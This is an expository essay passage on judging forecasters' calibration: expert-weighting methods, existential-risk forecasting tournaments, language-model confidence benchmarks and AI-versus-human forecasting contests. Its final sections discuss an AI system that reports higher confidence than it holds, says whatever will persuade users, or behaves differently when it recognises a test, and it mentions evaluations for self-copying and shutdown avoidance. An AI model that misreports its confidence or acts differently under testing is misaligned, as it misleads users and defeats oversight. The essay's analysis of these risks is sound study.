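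Records can mislead in the same way even when nobody is cheating. Suppose Anna's 90% claims come true 90% of the time on limestone and 50% of the time on clay, and she has made equally many on each. Her overall record shows 70%, which is wrong for both kinds of site. Ben could score limestone and clay separately, but he would then have half as many forecasts for each. Matching past cases more closely to the present one would leave him with even fewer.

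Calibration is much harder to check for long-range forecasts. A forecaster who makes predictions a month ahead can have a hundred of them scored within a few years. Predictions about what will happen by 2100 can't be scored until then unless the event happens earlier, so people have to judge long-range forecasters by their short-range results and hope that the skill carries over.

### Cooke's method

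Analysts who need expert advice on such matters can test the experts on questions from the same field with known answers. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the best-known method of this kind, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. It usually works like this:

1. The analysts collect questions from the experts' field whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't.
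2. For each question, every expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. There should be a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
3. The analysts work out how likely it is that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This is the expert's calibration score, also known as statistical accuracy.
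4. They also score how narrow the expert's ranges are, which is the information score.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight on the question they really care about. Experts with very low calibration scores can get no weight at all.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions with a range and a middle figure. The first expert's ranges miss the true value once, and the other nine true values fall about equally above and below her middle figures, so her calibration score is about 0.68. The second expert's ranges miss six times, three times on each side, which gives him a score of about 0.002. Even if his ranges are much narrower than hers, he will have almost no influence on the final answer.

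(This calibration score is high when calibration is good, unlike the one in Foster and Hart's formula.)

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, review 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. These experts had been chosen for consultation, often on serious risks, so hidden miscalibration is a problem among experts as well as amateurs.

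In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke report that the weighting beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. But they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and any rule that favours whoever did best on a set of questions will look good on those questions. A proper test would use the answers to the questions the experts were consulted about, and those answers are seldom known in time.

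After a database of studies was published in 2008, various researchers tried to avoid this problem by setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the result on the rest (Cooke 2013, *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*). But splitting ten questions leaves five for choosing the weights and five for checking them, so luck has a large effect on both.

*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* used expert judgment to forecast whether two species of invasive carp would settle in Lake Erie. The weighted combination of the experts' forecasts did somewhat worse on questions not used to set the weights, but it still beat the simple average of their forecasts.

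The method probably helps, though by less than 32 wins out of 33 suggests, and its inventor co-wrote both reviews. Ten questions are enough to catch gross overconfidence, but not to rank two fairly good experts. On ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would miss fewer than a calibrated colleague about 7% of the time, and would tie about 12% of the time. No number of questions about today's fish populations can show that an expert who answers them well can also predict an invasion.

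### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same doubt is central to the best-documented disagreement between people who are trusted for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records on questions mostly about the next two years. The experts were trusted for their knowledge of subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. So a superforecaster could doubt the experts' calibration, and an expert could doubt whether a good record on other topics meant much for questions about AI.

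The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median forecasts of the risk of catastrophe from all causes by 2100. It counts as a catastrophe the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2.13%. A reader's comment on the announcement gives their median for extinction caused by AI as 0.38%.

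The participants had months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

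This explanation is close to Cowen and Hanson's, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Someone who honestly believes that AI will be manageable for years and then dangerous would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. A person whose colleagues are mostly worried about AI could also overestimate other people's worry without wanting to.

There are also more mundane explanations. Participants who commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. According to one comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter cited a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's forecasters were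 less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had measured it in them.

### Eight weeks of closer argument

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to remove some of these excuses. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 22 people, eleven sceptical about the risk from AI and eleven concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

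| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups' odds changed by similar factors, about 1.3 and 1.2, although only the concerned group appears to have moved when the change is measured in percentage points. The gap between the groups in log-odds shrank by 8%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the project's arguments.

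Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader objected that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100.

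The concerned group and the sceptics differed over what happens afterwards, and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, a fairly ordinary disagreement. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what has often happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. These starting points are priors in the sense of the agreement theorems, and eight weeks of evidence and argument hardly changed them.

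People can be this stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. The scholars described someone changing their beliefs in about 34% of responses and no change in 24%. In most of the rest, they said it was complicated.

### Who had been more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

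The experts did better on AI, however. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
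| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results should shift a listener's trust on AI progress towards the experts, but they aren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four. If he treated them as independent, he would multiply the ratios between the columns and shift his odds by about 65 to 1 towards the experts. If he treated them as one event, the shift would be between 2 and 4 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower end. Both groups were surprised, so the results show that the experts were less wrong, but not that they were well calibrated.

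On climate technology, unlike AI, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which suggests that they may have been more enthusiastic about their own fields than perceptive about them.

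Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. But many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited the algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm.

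None of this settles who is right about 2100. The institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

But a score based on so few questions is partly luck, which makes correlations with it look weaker. Suppose that forecasting skill and worry about AI had a true correlation of 0.3, but lasting skill explained only a quarter of the differences in people's scores. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. The institute's conclusion that short-range accuracy provides limited evidence so far is therefore about the strongest the data can support.

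### Looking for questions that would move both sides

A better test would use near-term questions on which the two sides' views of the distant future lead to different forecasts. The adversarial collaboration looked for such questions, which it called cruxes, with answers due by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 5%.

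A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so she must think any finding that would raise her estimate many times over is unlikely. If a sceptic at 0.1% would rise to 5% after such a finding, she can't think the finding more than 2% likely, because 2% of 5% already makes up her whole 0.1%.

Such a question can still be an excellent test if the other side expects the event. If the concerned group gave the finding a 50% chance and the sceptics gave it 2%, the finding would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptics by about 2 to 1. But the two sides mostly expect the same things in the near term. The tournament's report, as quoted by a reader under the announcement, describes surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least worried about AI. To the extent that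 they agree, scores on these indicators cannot favour either side, so a test between them has to wait for the later events.

The groups also cared about different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about whether researchers can align AI with human intentions. The sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies, or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that changed one group's views would often not change the other's. Oddly, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

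In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues searched more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated how much they expected to learn from some of these questions, on a scale where 100% means learning whether the extinction will happen.

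The most informative question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. The best of the popular questions on existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. There were only eight raters, so the exact multiple doesn't mean much, but most public forecasting about AI seems to be about questions whose answers would barely affect the argument.

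More recent surveys by the institute show less disagreement on questions about the nearer future. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between experts and superforecasters, and where they did differ, experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the median expert put it at 62%.

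The median expert in the same survey gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale used in the tournament by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The experts' forecasts thus depend heavily on the speed of AI progress, which people will be able to observe within a few years. Different people answered different questions in 2022, so the figures don't show that anybody changed their mind.

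Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions, and another batch of the tournament's, will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute has not decided how far people should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

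## How well people can judge the calibration of AI systems

The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could at least follow each other's arguments, but a person who disagrees with a much more capable AI system may not be able to follow its reasoning. The system may identify exactly where she went wrong, while she can't tell whether a step that makes no sense to her is a mistake or just too hard for her to follow. But if the answers eventually become known, she can count how often the system is right.

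Suppose Lena and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no questions, and Lena is right 80% of the time and the system 95%. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, only the system is right on 19% of the questions (0.95 × 0.2) and only Lena is right on 4% (0.05 × 0.8), so the system is right in about 83% of their disagreements. In the best case for Lena, she is right about every question the system gets wrong, and the system is still right in 80% of their disagreements.

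Lena can work this out without understanding any of the answers, but she can't tell in which disagreements she is right. The system might be better at identifying them if it can predict where people like her make mistakes.

Being better at a task than someone else doesn't guarantee being able to judge how well they will do at it. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) asked the language model GPT-4.1 how likely learners were to get each step of a task right. Its estimates were 33 percentage points too high on average, and 47 points too high when it had more context. They barely correlated with which steps the learners got right (0.03, or 0.10 with more context). The study covered only one task, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.1.

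### What a chess player can learn from losing

In chess, results are enough to establish who is better. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today's best players have no realistic chance against an engine on a laptop. Lena, a club player, often can't see why the engine gives up a pawn, but she can still trust it to win. If she started with no idea how good it was and it has won all twenty of their games, she should give it about a 95% chance of winning the next one. The Elo ratings that chess federations use also depend only on results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, and one rated 800 points above about 99%.

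Lena can judge the chess engine by counting its wins because a game ends within hours, nobody disputes who won, and the next game is the same kind of task as the last. Winning is also what the engine's designers built it to do.

Lena's defeats reveal much less about whether the engine's estimates of its chances are calibrated. Suppose it estimates that it has a 90% chance of winning from the current position, and Lena thinks the position is even. She would probably lose from an even position too, so another defeat wouldn't show who was right. A fairer test is to take many positions that the engine rated at 90% and have two copies of it play them out. If the favoured side won only 75% of those games, the engine would be overconfident, even though it would still beat Lena every time.

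### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

Language models also have to be right often and to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Researchers can measure this confidence in several ways. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 100%. For a short answer, they can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".

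Companies often don't let outsiders see these numbers, so in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. This takes more computation, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Georgie, for example, would have repeated her outdated textbook's answer on every attempt.

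A model's stated percentage can differ from what its internal activity indicates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats that activity as a list of numbers and looks for directions in it, which are weighted sums of those numbers. One direction gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the model's answer was right. Another controlled the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. Calibration error fell substantially when the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the internal estimate.

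Training affects a model's calibration. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences between answers, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that this distorts its probabilities. But other training can improve the confidence a model reports. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a method that lets the model finish its reasoning, then rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. Afterwards, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, and the rate of confident errors fell more than tenfold. The model's reasoning stayed as accurate as before, and the improvement did not come from simply lowering its confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

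### How calibrated the models are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and ran the whole set three times. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the stated percentages with the Brier score, on which a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

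| | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The comparison with people used a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models, and nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

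Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% each time. Doing worse than that doesn't by itself show poor calibration, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a sign of it. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Random guesses score better only because they are usually wrong, which makes their results easier to forecast. However, no perfectly calibrated model can expect a score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show that it is badly miscalibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its good score comes partly from resolution rather than from calibration alone.

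Models look much worse calibrated on very hard questions. Scale AI's paper *Humanity's Last Exam* presents 2,500 questions that specialists wrote for an academic test of the same name. The first models that Scale AI tested got less than 10% right, with calibration errors (the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy) above 80 points. An encyclopedia article of the same name lists Scale AI's figures from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right with an error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46 points.

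These two models tied for first place on ConfidenceBench. A listener who had seen only that result would have raised Claude's stated confidence a little to correct for its underconfidence. On the exam, Claude's average stated confidence could have been as high as 80%, but only about a third of its answers were right.

The exam exaggerates the problem somewhat. Its organisers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, much as Dorst picked out the hard questions about cities, and later models probably share some of the same weaknesses. The answer key also contains mistakes. An investigation mentioned in the encyclopedia article suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question counts as overconfident. But neither problem seems large enough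 to explain a 50-point error. To correct a model's stated confidence, a person therefore needs its record on questions of similar difficulty, and she may find it hard to judge how difficult a question is for a model.

### What people think the models know

Most users never see a confidence figure. They read the model's answer and its explanation and form their own impression. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how good such impressions are with 301 people in the United States. (The study came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, as UC Irvine (2025) announced.)

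Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 questions with a model's answer to each and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. They calculated each model's own confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to the participants.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means no ability to tell them apart. The last column is for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

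| | The model's own confidence | People who read ordinary explanations | People who read matched explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 75% | 59% | 69% |
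| PaLM 2, discrimination | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 78% | 59% | 69% |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations mostly overestimated how accurate the models were. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the answers.

Some of the overestimation may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted every level of model confidence to be equally common, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o answered 63% of the chosen trivia questions correctly, but 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed too trusting. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did almost as well on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set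 (51%) and had the largest error.

In a second experiment, different participants read answers that were worded with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and that came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should be, but also when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. The extra length did not help people see whether the answer was right. Across the three models, discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may make this worse, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers.

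The last column of the table comes from this experiment. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. They chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, so the figures are somewhat too favorable. For GPT-3.5, the error averaged 20.3 points and discrimination averaged 65% across all the cut-offs they tried, still clearly better than with ordinary explanations.

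### Following and rejecting a model's answer

Steyvers and colleagues' participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Far fewer of the people in Agranov and colleagues' survey would have switched to a majority's prediction about the economy, but the survey's respondents thought they knew something about the subject, while most of these participants had little expertise to rely on.

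When people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always following it. Still, the models were right on about half of all the questions, so people tended to reject answers that were more likely to be wrong. The answers they chose instead were also better than chance, because a random pick from the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time.

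Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people see which answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. People who learn that an answer is probably wrong still need a better one, which outside an experiment they could look up or get from a specialist. Accurate warnings are therefore probably more useful than this result suggests.

People also judge how well a model will do one task by how well it does others. They do this with friends, expecting one who is fussy about grammar to write good sentences too. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, who wanted to show that people form beliefs about language models in the same way. Such inferences are reasonable with a friend because human skills tend to come in familiar combinations, but they are riskier with a model like Claude Opus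 4.6, whose stated confidence was slightly too low on one set of questions and far too high on another.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments come closer to the chess case, because people and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Until recently, the best people were clearly ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores on ForecastBench, a continuing test, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

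In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI system was probably as accurate as the superforecasters. That system, made by Cassi AI, runs several language models together, searches for recent information and has another model check the reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

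ForecastBench has two kinds of question. AI systems caught up with superforecasters in May on questions about future values in a data series, such as a share price. The other questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still led on these in April, by 80.3 points to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on these too.

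Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection in *Not So Fast* is fair. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would compare with systems that answered different questions two years later. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

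Another weakness of the questions from prediction platforms is that entrants see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. With that many tests, about 26 forecasters no better than the price would seem to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price. A program that just repeated the price would have outscored most of the field, so a good score on these questions doesn't show that a system can forecast well when no market exists to guide it.

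Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals. A score of 0 would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
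| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result, which Metaculus's Ben Wilson published on 1 December 2026, compares ten professionals with the ten best bots. It is close to a draw but imprecise. Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favor to about 6 in the bots' favor. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot.

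An AI won the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and AIs also came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

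Results on past questions deserve more suspicion. Developers can rerun a bot on old questions repeatedly, changing its instructions each time, and the bot's searches may turn up the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that narrowly beat the superforecasters' median in such a test, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. About 1.65% of the system's search results revealed the answer. Its only test on future events covered 64 markets, too few to show whether the system or the markets were more accurate.

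### When a person and a system disagree about a forecast

In early 2025, Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl. Professional forecasters gave it a 78% chance and bots gave it 20%. He didn't attend. The professionals had the better record at the time, so someone who followed the record would have sided with them and been wrong. This was no reason to ignore the record, because the bots had given the actual outcome 80% and the professionals 22%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1, and the professionals won that season easily. The two records are now about equal, so someone who knew nothing else should choose a probability about halfway between two such forecasts, which here is a little under 50%.

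The institute's earlier report on ForecastBench ranked the public's median forecast 22nd, below several language models, and the models have improved since. So when Lena disagrees with one of the best AI forecasters on an ordinary question about the next few months, she should usually move most of the way towards its figure, even if she doesn't know how it got there. A long and fluent explanation shouldn't move her any further unless she can check it.

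But Lena has to be sure the track record belongs to the system she is using. As a team, the ten best Metaculus bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. If she types her question into a chatbot, she can't assume its answer is as good as the tournament winner's.

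These tournaments also rank forecasters by accuracy, which isn't the same as calibration. Like Petra, an AI forecaster could score well by separating likely from unlikely events while exaggerating its confidence a little. *Tetlock Among the Machines* mentions that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Before Lena trusts a 99% forecast, she should look for data on how often the system's 99% forecasts have come true.

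Questions that look alike can call for different skills. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures. A system's good average across politics, sport and economics shouldn't persuade Lena to accept its forecast about AI.

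Lena may also know something the system doesn't. AI agents can't read every web page that people can, and they have no access to what she hears at work. Such knowledge is a better reason to hold out than a feeling of certainty, because she could have given it before she saw the system's answer. But she may overrate what she hears at work, so she should write down each disagreement, her reason for holding out, and who turned out to be right. If the system is right in 21 of the first 30, the odds are about 12 to 1 that it is right in 70% of such disagreements rather than half. Thirty disagreements could easily take a year, though, and by then the developer may have replaced the system.

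## Whether an AI system's record carries over to questions people cannot check

Lena can find out who was right about an ordinary forecast by waiting. Waiting won't help her learn whether a policy will do more good than harm over the next century, or whether a proof too long for anyone to read is sound. An AI system may state its confidence on such questions just as readily, but its record comes entirely from questions people could check.

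### A thousand checked answers

Suppose an AI system answered a thousand questions whose answers people know, claimed 90% confidence each time, and got 900 right. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the match between its confidence and its accuracy is unlikely to be luck. At least two hypotheses fit this record.

- Carry-over: the system's 90% claims come true 90% of the time on every kind of question.
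- Drop: they come true 90% of the time where people can check the answers, and 60% of the time where they can't.

Both predict about 900 right answers, so the record leaves the odds between them unchanged. Lena thinks they are equally likely, while her brother Max is 95% sure of carry-over. When the system claims 90% on a question nobody can check, they expect different things:

- Max: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%
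- Lena: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Max and Lena would still be 13.5 points apart after a million more checked answers. This is an identification problem, like the one Anna and Ben had with the aquifer, and they can disagree without either of them having made a mistake.

Lena, at 75%, should act on the system's answer if the loss from being wrong would be less than three times the gain from being right. Max, at 88.5%, should accept a loss of up to 7.7 times the gain. Their disagreement therefore matters only for decisions that fall between those two limits. They would both act if the possible loss were small compared with the gain, and both refuse if it were a hundred times the gain.

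Checking a few of the questions that nobody could check before would bring Max and Lena close to agreement, which the million answers could not do. Suppose somebody finds a way to check twenty such questions, and the system was right on eighteen. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the record carries over by 1.5 (90/60), and each wrong one divides them by 4 (40/10), so together they multiply the odds by about 92. Max and Lena would then expect the system to be right on 90.0% and 89.7% of the remaining questions. But the twenty have to be typical of the rest, and the questions that become checkable first are probably the easier ones.

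Until then, they can only argue about which hypothesis is more plausible. Max can say that the same system produces both kinds of answer, and that an accurate thermometer stays accurate when nobody knows the temperature. Lena can reply that uncheckable questions are often harder, concern a more distant future and come with fewer solved examples for the system to learn from. Her reply is a good reason not to be 95% sure that the record carries over, but it gives no particular reason to choose 50%, or an accuracy of 60%.

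### Wrong figures and false reports

The drop could have two causes. The system may be miscalibrated on questions people cannot check, so that its best estimate is 90% when it should be 60%. Or its best estimate may be 60% while it reports 90%. Developers can reward only the answers they can score, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently when it is not being tested.

Georgie was miscalibrated in trusting her outdated textbook. A salesman who praises a car he wouldn't buy is saying something he doesn't believe, so a disagreement with him isn't an honest one.

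For a single claim, Lena should expect 60% whether the system is consistently miscalibrated or reports whatever will persuade her. Over many claims, she can correct the figures of a consistently miscalibrated system, as a listener corrected those of Ines, the overconfident doctor. But a system that reports whatever will persuade her may switch to 99% as soon as she starts discounting its 90%.

Researchers might catch a false report by reading the system's internal estimate, which they can sometimes do better than chance. That wouldn't expose miscalibration, because the internal estimate would be wrong too. They have also tested this method only on questions with known answers, so Lena would have to ask whether the method's record carries over to questions people cannot check.

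### Looking for contradictions

Even if nobody knows the answer to a question, people may know how that answer must relate to the answers to other questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to look for mistakes in systems that may be better than any human judge. In their tests, a chess engine gave opposite assessments of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 made forecasts in which a sports record improved and then got worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge would grant a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

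In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a standard test for forecasts. These are four of their checks.

| Check | Questions | What the probabilities must satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P; not P | They add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | P; the same claim in other words | They are equal |
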